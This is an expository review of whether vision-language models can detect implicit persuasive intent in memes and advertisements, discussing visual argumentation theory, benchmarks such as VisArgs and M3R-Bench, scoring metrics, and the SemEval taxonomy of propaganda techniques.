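# Can multimodal models detect implicit persuasive intent in images and memes?

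## What it means to detect persuasion that an image does not state

Images and memes often carry a persuasive message that they don't put into words. In one invented example, a photograph shows families with suitcases walking down a ferry ramp into a small harbour town, and the caption reads "Reminder: lock your doors tonight." The photograph is ordinary, and the caption is common police advice. Together they lead a viewer to think that the families are thieves.

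This meme passes all the usual checks. A description of its contents (people, luggage, a boat, a sentence about doors) contains nothing objectionable. A fact-checker looking for a claim finds only advice, which is neither true nor false. A forgery check finds an unedited photograph. Tools that look for traces of editing in the pixels are also no help against authentic pictures paired with false claims about what they show, which *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked images that runs to late 2023, found to be extremely common. The survey adds that the false context is not always explicit.

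Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a dataset of 10,000 memes around this effect. Their example is the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is harmless until it appears over a picture of a skunk. For many of the hateful memes, they also made "benign confounders", minimal changes to the picture or the text that make the meme harmless. The ferry meme's smear would likewise disappear if the same caption appeared over a photograph of a dark street, or if the words "The 6:15 is running late" appeared over the same ferry. On a test set where guessing scores 50%, picture-only classifiers reached about 52% accuracy and the text-only classifier about 63%. The best model with both reached 69%, and people 85%. These models are long out of date, but their ordering shows that much of a meme's meaning comes from the combination of picture and text.

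Implicit persuasive intent is a maker's aim to change what viewers believe, feel or do without stating the claim outright. A meme is an image, usually with short overlaid text, that people copy, alter and share. The definition that *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes from the media scholar Ryan Milner stresses that memes are "extensively remixed and recirculated", while the main research datasets limit memes to photographs with a caption on top. The AI models that might detect this intent are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. They include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

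This question matters in practice because platforms have far too many posts for people to inspect, and VLMs are the obvious substitute. Memes also play a central part in political conflict, as *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) notes in its work on Ukrainian wartime memes. Yet *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons VLMs gave for their verdicts on hateful memes and reports that the models still tend to ignore context and irony.

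### Persuasion, manipulation and misleading content

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It defines manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, in which the influencer deliberately bypasses the target's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

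Exactly where the line runs is unsettled, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; March 2026 version) roughly groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential theory in the first group defines manipulation as hidden influence, but it has trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. A revised version says that the intent is hidden rather than the influence, so the target may know that someone is trying to influence her without knowing his aim. This version fits memes rather well. Anyone scrolling past the ferry meme can tell that somebody wants a reaction, but its maker can deny the intended point by saying that it is only a reminder.

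Much implicit persuasion is harmless or even beneficial. A road-safety poster might show an empty chair at a family dinner above the words "Text her once you've parked." The poster never states that texting while driving kills people, and few would call it manipulative. Detecting implicit persuasion is therefore not enough to identify manipulation, and a platform that removed every image flagged for implicit persuasion would take down charity appeals and much advertising.

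Unlike false content, which conflicts with the facts, misleading content can be accurate in every part and still leave people with a false belief. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much each kind had reduced American Facebook users' willingness to get COVID-19 vaccines. They studied links to articles rather than memes, but the result bears on what a detector should look for. Per view, the misleading links that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than the flagged ones, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the estimated drop in vaccination intentions as 2.28 percentage points per user for unflagged vaccine-sceptical content and 0.05 points for flagged content, a 46-fold difference. A typical unflagged item was a true story about a healthy young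 person who died after a vaccination.

Hateful memes raise the same issue more sharply. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) argues that a meme becomes hateful when it combines a presupposed context with a false claim, and that presupposition alone is not enough. On a strict reading, the ferry meme would not count as hateful, because the viewer supplies its only false claim. That seems wrong, and it suggests that a detector has to work out the implied claim before it can apply such a test.

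### Four things a detector may be asked for

"Detect the persuasion" can stand for four different requests. A user may want the argument: the reasons an image offers and the conclusion it points to. For the ferry meme this is something like "strangers are arriving, strangers steal, so be on your guard", with "and stop the ferry" perhaps to follow. (Philosophers dispute whether pictures can argue at all.)

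The user may instead want the technique, which is a label from a fixed list of rhetorical devices. Andrushko et al. tested VLMs on this task with 200 Ukrainian memes. The ferry meme would probably get the labels "smears" and "appeal to fear".

A model can also be asked how well an image supports a message that the user supplies. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) gives models an image and a message, asks whether the image's persuasiveness is high or low, and checks the answers against viewers' ratings. The ferry picture may strongly support the message "This town should turn new arrivals away" and barely support "Buy a better lock". The verdict concerns the image's effect on viewers, so an image intended to persuade can still score low if it is unconvincing.

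Finally, the maker's intent may not be clear from the image alone. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a meme about knowing the difference between "stack" and "heap". Programmers read the words as technical terms and take the meme as an inside joke, while in a general forum they can describe the state of a pile of things. The dataset therefore keeps each meme with its post and the top comment.

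The four answers can differ for the same image. Suppose a resident shares the ferry meme in a town group. A woman whose grandmother is in the photograph then reposts it under the title "Grandma, still at large", and a teacher reposts it under "This is going round. Here is how it works."

| | Original post | Repost as satire | Repost as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument of the whole post | Newcomers steal, so be on guard | The fear of newcomers is absurd | This is a smear, so do not pass it on |
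| Technique in the image | Smears, appeal to fear | The same | The same |
| Support for "turn new arrivals away" | Probably high | Low, for viewers who get the joke | Low, for viewers who read the title |
| Intent of the person posting | To turn the town against newcomers | To mock that attitude | To protect people from it |

Reposting a meme does not change what its maker intended, so a claim about "intent" needs to specify whether it means the maker's or the poster's. A detector that receives only the image file gets identical input in all three columns. If it reports the poster's intent as hostile each time, it is wrong in two of them, and a platform that acts on the report removes the teacher's warning along with the smear.

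### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers (vectors), and writes an answer by predicting one token after another. An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the process in Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A projection then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the size that the language model uses, and these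 "visual tokens" go into the prompt with the words of the question. The model also receives a meme's caption this way, as part of the picture.

The connection needs training, and much of the training material consists of images with captions. In the common recipe that *LatentLens* (2026) sets out, the developer leaves the encoder and the language model as they are and adjusts only the projection, so as to make this quantity small:

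$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the caption that came with the image, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token in turn. The loss $L$ falls as the actual caption becomes more probable, so training rewards a model for including what caption writers include, but not for adding anything they leave out.

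Caption writers tend to leave out an image's purpose, sometimes because they are told to. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected over a million captions for *Microsoft COCO Captions*, a dataset that researchers still use. They told the writers not to describe what might have happened before or after the scene, or what a person in it might say. Under those rules, a good caption for the ferry photograph is "Several people with suitcases walk down a ramp from a boat." *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) shows how far a literal description can be from the meaning. In one meme, the cartoon cat Tom shakes hands with two small cats. The poster meant that he was grateful to his only two followers, one of whom was his own second account.

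Captions that people write unprompted on the web are less literal but leave out other things. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that people are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in the photograph, because they skip what seems obvious or irrelevant. In their tests, more data and larger models did not make up for these omissions, but captions from annotators with explicit instructions did help. They studied counting, negation, and spatial and temporal relations, so applying the finding to persuasion is an inference. It seems a safe one, because someone who posts an insinuation has good reason not to spell it out in the caption.

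Newer training sets do not obviously close the gap. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's family of open models, the developers used another model to rewrite web captions, adding object attributes, spatial layout and context. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), they also filtered advertisements, promotional content and clickbait out of web documents that mix text and images. This filtering is sensible for most purposes, but it removes many openly persuasive images.

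All this makes literal description the default, but that default can change. The language model inside a VLM was trained on a great deal of text about propaganda and prejudice, and later stages of training go well beyond captions. Annotators will also write about purpose if asked. For *HL Dataset* (2023), researchers showed people 14,997 COCO images and asked where the scene was, what the subject was doing and why.

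### Scoring a detector

One small count is enough to explain the scores that researchers report. Suppose a test set holds 100 memes, of which human labellers marked 20 as smears. A detector flags 30 memes, and 15 of these are among the 20. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, here 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of deserving items that the detector flagged, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The other 15 flagged memes are false positives: harmless posts under suspicion. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean,

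$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.75}{0.50 + 0.75} = 0.60,$$

which stays low if either of the two is low. Tests of technique labelling often use a hierarchical F1, which gives part credit for a wrong label from the same family as the right one.

Accuracy can be very misleading when the thing being detected is rare. The detector above is right about 80 memes in 100 (15 smears and 65 harmless memes), and so is a detector that never flags anything. *ArPoMeme* (2026) tested VLMs zero-shot, meaning with instructions only, on 549 Arabic political memes. One task was to identify calls to action, which appeared in only about 3.4% of the memes. Llama 3.2 had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.034, which is what a model gets by flagging every meme. A model called AIN found none of the calls to action but still had an accuracy of 0.916. Flagging nothing would have given it an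 accuracy of about 0.966.

All of these scores take the human labels as correct, so it matters how far the humans agree. The usual measure is kappa, which discounts the agreement that would come about by chance. The count above serves again if the detector's place goes to a second person, who marks 30 memes as smears where the first marked 20, with 15 in common. The two agree on 80 memes in 100. Two people who marked 20% and 30% of the memes at random would still agree on $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.62$ of them, so

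$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47,$$

where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kiela and colleagues report 0.68 for hatefulness, from annotators with four hours of training in a written definition. For the poster's intent, Zhao and colleagues reached 0.81, but their annotators had the whole post in front of them, and the memes came from forums where people mostly joke and complain. Makers who hide their purpose are unlikely to be so easy to agree about. Park and Kim dealt with disagreement by leaving it out: they kept only the 562 image-message pairs that all four raters had placed near the top or near the bottom of the scale. That gives a clean test, on the cases where people find the answer easy.

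## Recovering the argument an image makes

Agreement is easy to measure when people choose labels from a list. It is harder to measure when they say what an image argues, because each person gives a conclusion and reasons in their own words. Two careful viewers may phrase the same argument differently or find different arguments. A test for VLMs still needs an answer key, and philosophers have disputed since the 1990s whether images contain enough to determine one.

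### What the viewer adds

In *Rhetoric of the Image* (1964), the French critic Roland Barthes analysed an advertisement for Panzani pasta. It shows packets of pasta, a tin and fresh vegetables spilling out of a string shopping bag, which Barthes called its literal, or "denoted", meaning. It also has "connoted" meanings. The open bag suggests a return from the market, and so freshness, while the reds and greens suggest Italy, at least to people who share the French stereotype of it. A picture can suggest many things at once, and Barthes thought that captions often "anchor" it by steering viewers towards some meanings and away from others.

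A small survey suggests how people interpret an image without its anchoring text. Žagar (2018), in *Perception, inference, and understanding in visual argumentation (and beyond)*, showed 26 Slovenian students a 1970s drawing of a fish with a cigarette on a hook, after removing the words "don't you get hooked!" Twelve students thought the drawing was probably directed against smoking. Others saw a joke, a warning to anglers about polluted water or a protest on behalf of fish, and three couldn't decide, even though the question had listed an anti-smoking advertisement among the possible answers. Žagar had no comparison group that saw the words, so the survey doesn't show how much they would have helped.

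Finding an argument takes more work than noticing a connotation. In the ferry meme, a viewer has to pick out the parts that matter (the suitcases, the boat and the caption, but not the weather). The viewer also needs context, such as knowing that the town has been quarrelling about newcomers, and background beliefs, such as that people lock their doors against thieves. The viewer can then state some reasons (premises) and what they support (the conclusion).

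### The Amsterdam poster

The philosopher Leo Groarke (1996), in *Logic, Art and Argument*, set out to show that informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning, can handle pictures as well as sentences. One of his examples is a poster for the University of Amsterdam. It has a black-and-white photograph of the university's three chief administrators, all men, who stand in front of the main entrance and block the view of it. The words on it, in Žagar's translation, are "University of Amsterdam—for Women". The committee that commissioned the poster explained that it wanted more women at the university and that there was still a long way to go. Groarke's reconstruction is short:

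- Premise: the university's three chief administrators are all men.
- Conclusion: the university needs more women.

Ralph Johnson (2003), in *Why “Visual Arguments” aren’t Arguments*, objected that the image determines neither the premise nor the conclusion. To get the premise from the photograph, he argued, viewers must already know who the three men are and what building they are standing in front of. He also listed five other conclusions that the poster might equally suggest, namely that the university needs more women in key administrative positions, that it wants to hire women for those positions, that it needs more women professors, that it needs more women in tenured posts, or that it recognises a problem with its gender balance. Some people he showed the poster to took it the opposite way, as advice to women to stay away from a place where men would stand in their path.

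Johnson also objected that the argument Groarke reconstructs is weak, because the sex of three administrators doesn't show that a whole university needs more women. Yet the poster has some force even for people who don't know the background. If the reconstruction is less persuasive than the poster, it has probably left out whatever makes the poster persuasive.

The printed words may be part of what is missing. Groarke himself describes how artists deny a claim by pairing it with a picture that contradicts it, as when Honoré Daumier gave the title "The Conqueror" to a drawing of a debauched soldier with a bottle and a whip. Read this way, the poster's argument is that the university calls itself a place for women, but men hold its top posts, so it has a long way to go. This argument is better and closer to what the committee said, but it depends on the caption, so it doesn't support the claim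 that the picture argues by itself.

Žagar showed the same 26 students the poster with a translation of its words. Twelve called it a joke or a parody, though the question had suggested both answers. Two thought it might be an advertisement asking women to enrol, and a third gave a similar answer. One student thought it criticised a system that was unfair to women, and another thought it was meant to discourage women from enrolling. The students were young people in Slovenia in 2017, not the poster's intended audience, so their answers are limited evidence of how well it worked in Amsterdam. But a VLM given an image without its place, date or source is in much the same position as the students.

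### Can a picture argue at all?

Groarke argues that critics hold pictures to a standard that sentences don't meet either. Words are often vague and emotional, and verbal arguments often leave a premise or even the conclusion unstated. Some pictures, such as maps and pointed cartoons, are quite precise. If we fill in what a speech leaves unstated, he sees no reason not to do the same for a poster.

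Axel Barceló Aspeitia develops this reply in *Words and Images in Argumentation*. Even a complete sentence such as "I am hungry" needs context, because we have to know who is speaking to know who is hungry. Pictures need context too. A restaurant can use a photograph of noodles in its menu to tell customers that it serves the dish, and a customer can point at the same photograph to order it. Words and pictures can also supply different parts of one statement. On a "wanted" poster, the word means that somebody is wanted and the photograph shows who.

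This last example also counts against Johnson's view that we have to translate pictures into words before we can treat them as premises. According to Barceló Aspeitia, people who look at a wanted poster understand it without forming any particular sentence, such as "This man is wanted" or "Someone who looks like this is wanted", although a sentence can describe what they understood.

J. Anthony Blair was more cautious than Groarke. *Visual Argumentation* (2010) quotes Blair's definition of visual arguments as arguments "expressed visually", such as in paintings, photographs or cartoons. Barceló Aspeitia draws on Blair for two conditions that make this definition demanding. The image must have a clear structure of premises and conclusion, and it must be more than a hint from which the viewer reconstructs a verbal argument. Aberdein's *Virtuous Norms for Visual Arguers* points out that if an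 image meets these conditions, both Blair and Groarke would judge its reasoning much as they would judge a text. For example, Groarke examines a 1993 Toronto billboard that put the Ontario premier's labour reforms next to Lenin and Marx. He calls it guilt by association and suggests that a critic should question the association.

The sceptics deny that pictures have the structure that Blair's conditions require. *Why Images Cannot be Arguments, But Moving Ones Might* (Champagne and Pietarinen, 2019) quotes David Fleming's 1996 objection that nobody can reliably separate what a picture asserts from its evidence for the assertion. A critic can attack the claim and the reason separately in a sentence with "because", but not in a photograph of three men in front of a door. Fleming added that nobody can refute a picture without using words.

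Steven Patterson (2010), in *A picture held us Captive*, borrows Wittgenstein's example of a picture that shows an old man on a steep path, leaning on a stick, who could be climbing or sliding backwards. Patterson finds a similar ambiguity in a cartoon that Groarke and a co-author had used, in which a weedy George Bush sees a muscular figure in a mirror. According to the caption, the mirror belongs to the White House press office and reflects the economy, so readers take the cartoon as mockery of official optimism. Without the caption, Bush might be picturing a goal he means to work towards. That reading sounds silly, but Patterson asks what mistake someone who adopted it would be making. He thinks images have nothing comparable to the shared rules of language that let us say when someone has misunderstood a sentence, and he sees a caption as a set of directions for reading the picture.

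Much of this dispute is about how broadly to define "argument". Patterson accepts that images can be elements of argumentation, and Champagne and Pietarinen say that arguments can include images. They object to the idea that a picture can make an argument without help, a case that rarely arises. Johnson noticed that only one of Groarke's examples, an engraving by Albrecht Dürer, had no words. Memes nearly always have a caption, and they appear in a feed, under a name, among other posts. For memes, the defenders seem right that picture, words and context can together convey premises and a conclusion. But the sceptics' question about what counts as a misreading remains, and anyone who grades a model has to answer it.

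### What an answer key can ask for

Suppose a test uses the Amsterdam poster and the answer key contains only Groarke's conclusion. A model that answers "The university needs more women in key administrative positions" would get no marks, although the photograph supports this conclusion better than it supports Groarke's. A fair key would list several acceptable readings and the background knowledge each one assumes.

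A grader could still reject some readings. Champagne and Pietarinen discuss an advertisement for kitchen gloves in which an ill-fitting item replaces part of a set of glasses, next to the words "Keep the whole set" and "Extra Grip". They ask how the image could rule out the reading that the gloves had already broken the glassware, so nobody should buy them. The image alone probably couldn't, but viewers know that companies don't pay for advertisements against their own products, so a grader can mark that answer wrong. With an anonymous meme the grader often has no such knowledge, and then "it depends on who posted this" should be an acceptable answer.

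Whoever writes the key also has to state whose reading it records. The committee's statement is good evidence of what the poster's makers meant, and Žagar's survey is some evidence of what strangers take from it. These two readings hardly overlap, so a model that predicted "most people will think this is a joke" could be right about viewers but wrong about what the makers meant.

Test designers often avoid these problems by using multiple choice, where the right answer only has to be better than the other options. The difficulty then depends heavily on who writes those options.

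### Turning arguments into test questions

VisArgs, a dataset from 2024, is the most direct attempt to put visual arguments into testable form. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning*, collected 1,611 images, of which 914 are advertisements and 697 are cartoons. In one, a polar bear stands on a shrinking ice floe, and the image links the melting ice to factory emissions. The conclusion is that industrial pollution needs to fall. For each image the dataset records "visual premises", which are things to see in the picture, each with a box around the relevant region. It also records "commonsense premises", which the viewer has to supply, and an "argument tree" that connects both through intermediate steps to the conclusion. In the same format, the ferry meme would look something like this:

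- Visual premises: people with suitcases walk down a ramp from a ferry; the caption reads "Reminder: lock your doors tonight."
- Commonsense premises: people who come off a ferry with suitcases are new arrivals; people lock their doors against thieves.
- Intermediate conclusion: the new arrivals are the reason for the reminder.
- Conclusion: the new arrivals are likely to steal, so the town should be on its guard.

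The average image in VisArgs has 3.17 visual premises and 3.46 commonsense premises, so slightly more than half of the premises its argument needs are not in the picture.

The dataset gives one reading per image, which Chung and colleagues describe as one possible interpretation, not a claim about what the creator meant. This is less of a problem than it would be for the Amsterdam poster, because they looked for images that people could interpret easily. People found it hard to write argument trees from scratch, so OpenAI's GPT-4o produced drafts for human workers to correct. If the draft conclusion was wrong, the workers dropped the image. The researchers discarded 1,593 of 3,204 images at this stage. This matters for the scores because the remaining images lean towards those that GPT-4o could already interpret, at least with the relevant details in front of it.

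A second benchmark, *Benchmarking VLMs' Reasoning About Persuasive Atypical Images* (Malakouti, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2024), concerns advertisements that show impossible things. In one example, a beer has the texture of feathers to suggest that it is light. In another, potato chips take the place of flames to suggest that the chips are spicy. These visual metaphors present one thing as another so that viewers attribute a property of the second to the first.

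The benchmark has three new tasks. In the classification task, a model identifies the kind of oddity in an image, such as one object inside another or one object in another's usual place. In the retrieval task, it picks the sentence that describes the oddity correctly. The wrong options name other objects, swap the roles of the two objects, or describe a relation that isn't there. In the recognition task, the model is given the relation and names the two objects. Malakouti and colleagues also include an older task, in which the model chooses the statement that gives an advertisement's message as an action and a reason, such as "I should drink Carlings because it's light." The scoring for this task is more lenient than in VisArgs, because each advertisement has three such statements from human annotators and all of them count as correct.

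### Seeing the parts and choosing among them

A model could fail these tests because it can't recognize what is in the picture, identify which parts matter, or infer the message from those parts. VisArgs separates these possibilities better than most tests do. In one task, the model matches the description of a visual premise to a region of the image. In another, it is given an intermediate conclusion and three visual premises, and picks the premise that supports the conclusion. The two wrong options come either from other images or from a different part of the same image's argument.

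| Task in VisArgs | Model | Model's accuracy | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a description to a marked region | SigLIP | 86.4% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Pick the supporting detail; wrong options from random other images | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Pick the supporting detail; wrong options from the same image | LLaVA-1.5 | 67.4% | 98% | 33.3% |
| Pick the supporting detail; wrong options from the same image | GPT-4o | 79.5% | 98% | 33.3% |

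LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, almost never chose a detail that wasn't in the picture. When all three details were in the picture, it chose the wrong one about a third of the time. GPT-4o did better but was still wrong about one time in five (the paper's abstract gives its score as 78.5%).

Seeing was therefore the smaller problem, though not a negligible one. When specialised detectors had to draw the box themselves, the best of them put it in roughly the right place only 55% of the time. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the regions, which often don't coincide with a single concrete object. Another check supports the table's result: when the researchers gave some models a cropped picture of the correct region along with the question, Unified-IO-2's score rose from 34.7% to 84.4%. The crop reveals most of the answer, since the model only has to match it to a description,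 but the result still shows that the model could recognise the detail once somebody else had chosen it.

Even a long description of an image can leave out visual premises that the image's argument needs. Chung and colleagues inspected detailed captions that three models wrote for 100 images. No model mentioned all of an image's visual premises in more than 14% of cases.

The advertisement benchmark has a similar result. LLaVA picked the right description of the oddity for only 19% of the images. Malakouti and colleagues then had LLaVA describe each image in detail and gave the text to GPT-4 without the image. GPT-4 chose correctly 58% of the time. LLaVA's descriptions evidently contained enough information for a better reasoner to work out many of the answers, but LLaVA couldn't use that information when it answered directly. Naming the objects was hard even for the best VLM in the test,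 OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4V, which gave an answer close to the annotators' for 47% of the images in a smaller sample. LLaVA did so for 31% of the full set.

### Drawing the conclusion

How often a model picks out an advertisement's message depends heavily on the wrong options it is given. Earlier tests took these from other advertisements, so a model could rule out any statement that mentioned an object missing from the image. LLaVA chose correctly 94% of the time with such options. Malakouti and colleagues replaced them with altered versions of the correct statements. For the light beer, these included a statement that people should avoid beer because it would make them feel good, and one that praised the beer for being heavy. LLaVA's accuracy on the same 250 advertisements fell to 27%.

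LLaVA coped when the altered statement named the wrong object, but made mistakes when the object was right and the action, reason or adjective had changed. It had been matching objects to words, and "drink beer" and "avoid beer" contain the same object. Park and Kim found much the same weakness in their tests of whether an image supports its message. Adding the annotators' description of what was odd about the picture to the prompt raised LLaVA's accuracy only from 26% to 35%, so most of its difficulty was in interpreting what the picture showed.

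Malakouti and colleagues conclude that VLMs reason less well than language models that work from text. Their results for weaker VLMs support this, but those for GPT-4V do so less clearly. GPT-4V chose the correct statement for 87% of the advertisements from the image alone. GPT-4 reached 97% from a written description, but it had also written the wrong options, which may have made them easier for it to spot. Even in 2024, the best VLM could usually choose an advertisement's message from a list of close alternatives.

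A model's answer is harder to score when it states the message in its own words instead of choosing from a list. VisArgs compares the model's conclusion with the annotated one using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. GPT-4o scored 25.5 from the image alone, 34.3 with the visual and commonsense premises added, and 41.0 with the full argument tree.

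A small version of Llama 3 scored 30.2 when given the list of visual premises without the image. It beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model that was given the whole image. Chung and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the main difficulty is selecting the relevant visual details. They are probably right about the models of that time, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The annotators chose the visual premises because they led to the conclusion, so the list already contains part of the reasoning.

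We also can't tell from the scores how many of GPT-4o's conclusions were wrong. BERTScore agreed well with human verdicts in a small check, but it compares each answer with a single reference answer, so a defensible reading that differs from the annotators' gets a low score. Johnson's rival conclusions would score low for the same reason if the only reference answer were Groarke's.

### Newer models and the habit of reading too much in

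The models in these tests are old, but work from 2026 suggests that implied meaning is still harder for VLMs than literal content. *MetaphorStar* (2026) says that current models excel at identifying objects and describing scenes, but treats what an image implies as a separate, harder problem. The most detailed recent results are in *M$^3$R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, on visual and verbal metaphors. Both models have since had successors.

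The benchmark has 1,000 items, each an image with some text, and 786 of them are commercial or public-service advertisements. The model identifies whether the item contains a metaphor and, if so, names its target (what the metaphor is about) and its source (what the target is likened to). One advertisement, for example, presents a solar farm (the target) as a flowing river (the source). The model also classifies the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. An item counts as correct only if every answer is right. GPT-5.5 got 18.4% of the items correct, or 23.0% with a more elaborate prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12.4%.

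The test that produced these very low numbers consists of hard cases by design. Jiang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5, label a large pool of images, and kept only those on which no three models agreed about everything. The results therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 misunderstands four in five advertisements in general.

The scoring also punishes one kind of mistake severely. Of the 1,000 items, 490 contain no metaphor, and for these a model only has to say so and get the sentiment right. GPT-5.5 judged sentiment correctly 75.7% of the time. A model that was equally good at sentiment on these items, and that answered "no metaphor" to everything, would score about

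$$0.49 \times 0.757 \approx 0.37,$$

which is twice GPT-5.5's result and nearly as good as the 37.9% of a small model that the researchers trained for the task.

GPT-5.5 does so much worse than this because it finds too many metaphors. It misjudged whether there was a metaphor in 407 items. For the 510 real metaphors, its answers about the target averaged 0.687 in similarity to the key, with each missed metaphor scored as zero. No answer can score above 1, so it missed at most $510 \times (1 - 0.687)$, or about 159. At least 248 of its errors must therefore be items where it reported a metaphor and the annotators did not, which is just over half of the items without one. LLaVA showed a cruder form of the same bias in the advertisement benchmark. It recognised every image in which one object was inside another, but only 18% of the images it labelled that way were correctly labelled.

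This kind of over-reading would be a significant problem in a detector of implicit persuasion. The ferry photograph captioned "The 6:15 is running late" has no hidden message, but a model biased toward finding one may report one anyway.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 100 errors by GPT-4o, which was no longer a new model by then. In 43, it relied on slogans or other promotional language and ignored the picture. In another 21, it misread the picture. In 26, it answered with an abstract theme where the answer key had a concrete thing, such as "low-carbon development" instead of the solar farm. Some of these 26 answers are wrong only by the rules of this test, since someone who wanted to know what the advertisement was arguing for might well prefer "low-carbon development".

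The models' reliance on slogans is harder to excuse, and they also rely on what usually appears together in images. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) reported that current models still struggle with images that violate common expectations, where this second shortcut fails. That test isn't about persuasion, but a model that relies on the words, or on what such pictures usually mean, will find nothing wrong with memes like the ferry one.

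## Labelling persuasion techniques in memes

A model's answers are easier to grade when it picks from a fixed list of persuasion techniques than when it writes free-form arguments, because its picks either match the annotators' labels or don't. One widely used list comes from a contest at SemEval, a series of public competitions in language technology. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) defines the list's 22 techniques, and their companion paper, *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), describes the memes they labelled.

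### Where the list comes from

The list grew out of earlier efforts to teach people to recognise propaganda. The American educator Clyde Miller named seven techniques in a 1939 address. Later writers split these up or added others, and by 2019 Wikipedia covered 69. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues chose 18 for labelling the news in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). They wanted techniques that an annotator could recognise from the article alone, so they left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side. An annotator has to know which facts are missing to notice it.

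The list of techniques has no label for misleading by omission, and this gap matters. For example, the true story of a healthy young person who died after a vaccination misleads people mainly through what it leaves out. An annotator could perhaps label it an appeal to fear, but that label would not cover the omission.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a contest on news articles, reduced the list of 18 techniques to 14 classes. The 2021 contest used all 18 and added four that suit memes: smears, glittering generalities, transfer and appeal to strong emotions.

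### The 22 techniques

*SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) later grouped the techniques under the three classical means of persuasion: ethos (the character or standing of people), pathos (emotion) and logos (reasoning). Some techniques belong to two groups.

| Group | Subgroup | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Ad hominem (attacks on a person) | Smears, name calling, doubt, reductio ad Hitlerum, whataboutism* |
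| Ethos | None | Glittering generalities, appeal to authority*, bandwagon*, transfer* |
| Pathos | None | Loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, appeal to strong emotions, appeal to fear or prejudice*, flag-waving*, transfer* |
| Logos | Justification | Slogans, appeal to authority*, bandwagon*, appeal to fear or prejudice*, flag-waving* |
| Logos | Reasoning: distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism* |
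| Logos | Reasoning: simplification | Causal oversimplification, black-and-white fallacy, thought-terminating cliché |
| Logos | None | Repetition, obfuscation |

A smear is an attempt to damage the reputation of a person or group. Name calling attaches a label that the audience hates or admires, such as "warmonger". Whataboutism answers a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy, as when a government deflects questions about its human rights record by bringing up slavery in the United States. Glittering generalities attach valued words or symbols, such as peace or freedom, to a person or cause.

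An appeal to fear builds support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. Causal oversimplification gives one cause for something that has several. The annotators' guidelines illustrate it with a meme that reads "You can't get rich in politics unless you are a crook." A thought-terminating cliché is a short phrase that discourages further discussion, such as "It is what it is."

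Transfer means projecting the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another. In the guidelines' example, a hammer and sickle covers photographs of two Republican politicians. Annotators may apply the labels for transfer and appeal to strong emotions only to images. The contest defines an appeal to strong emotions as the use of emotive images, and emotive words already have their own label, loaded language. The hammer-and-sickle meme also links a politician to communism in words, with the nickname "Moscow Mitch", but the annotators label the nickname as name calling. The restriction therefore keeps the labels apart, even though words can also stir emotions and create associations.

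The labels overlap a good deal. *Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (Nayak and Kosseim, 2024) quotes a training example from the 2024 contest, "Don't expect a broken government to fix itself," which is labelled as loaded language, slogans and name calling. The word "broken" probably accounts for two of those labels.

### From Facebook feed to test set

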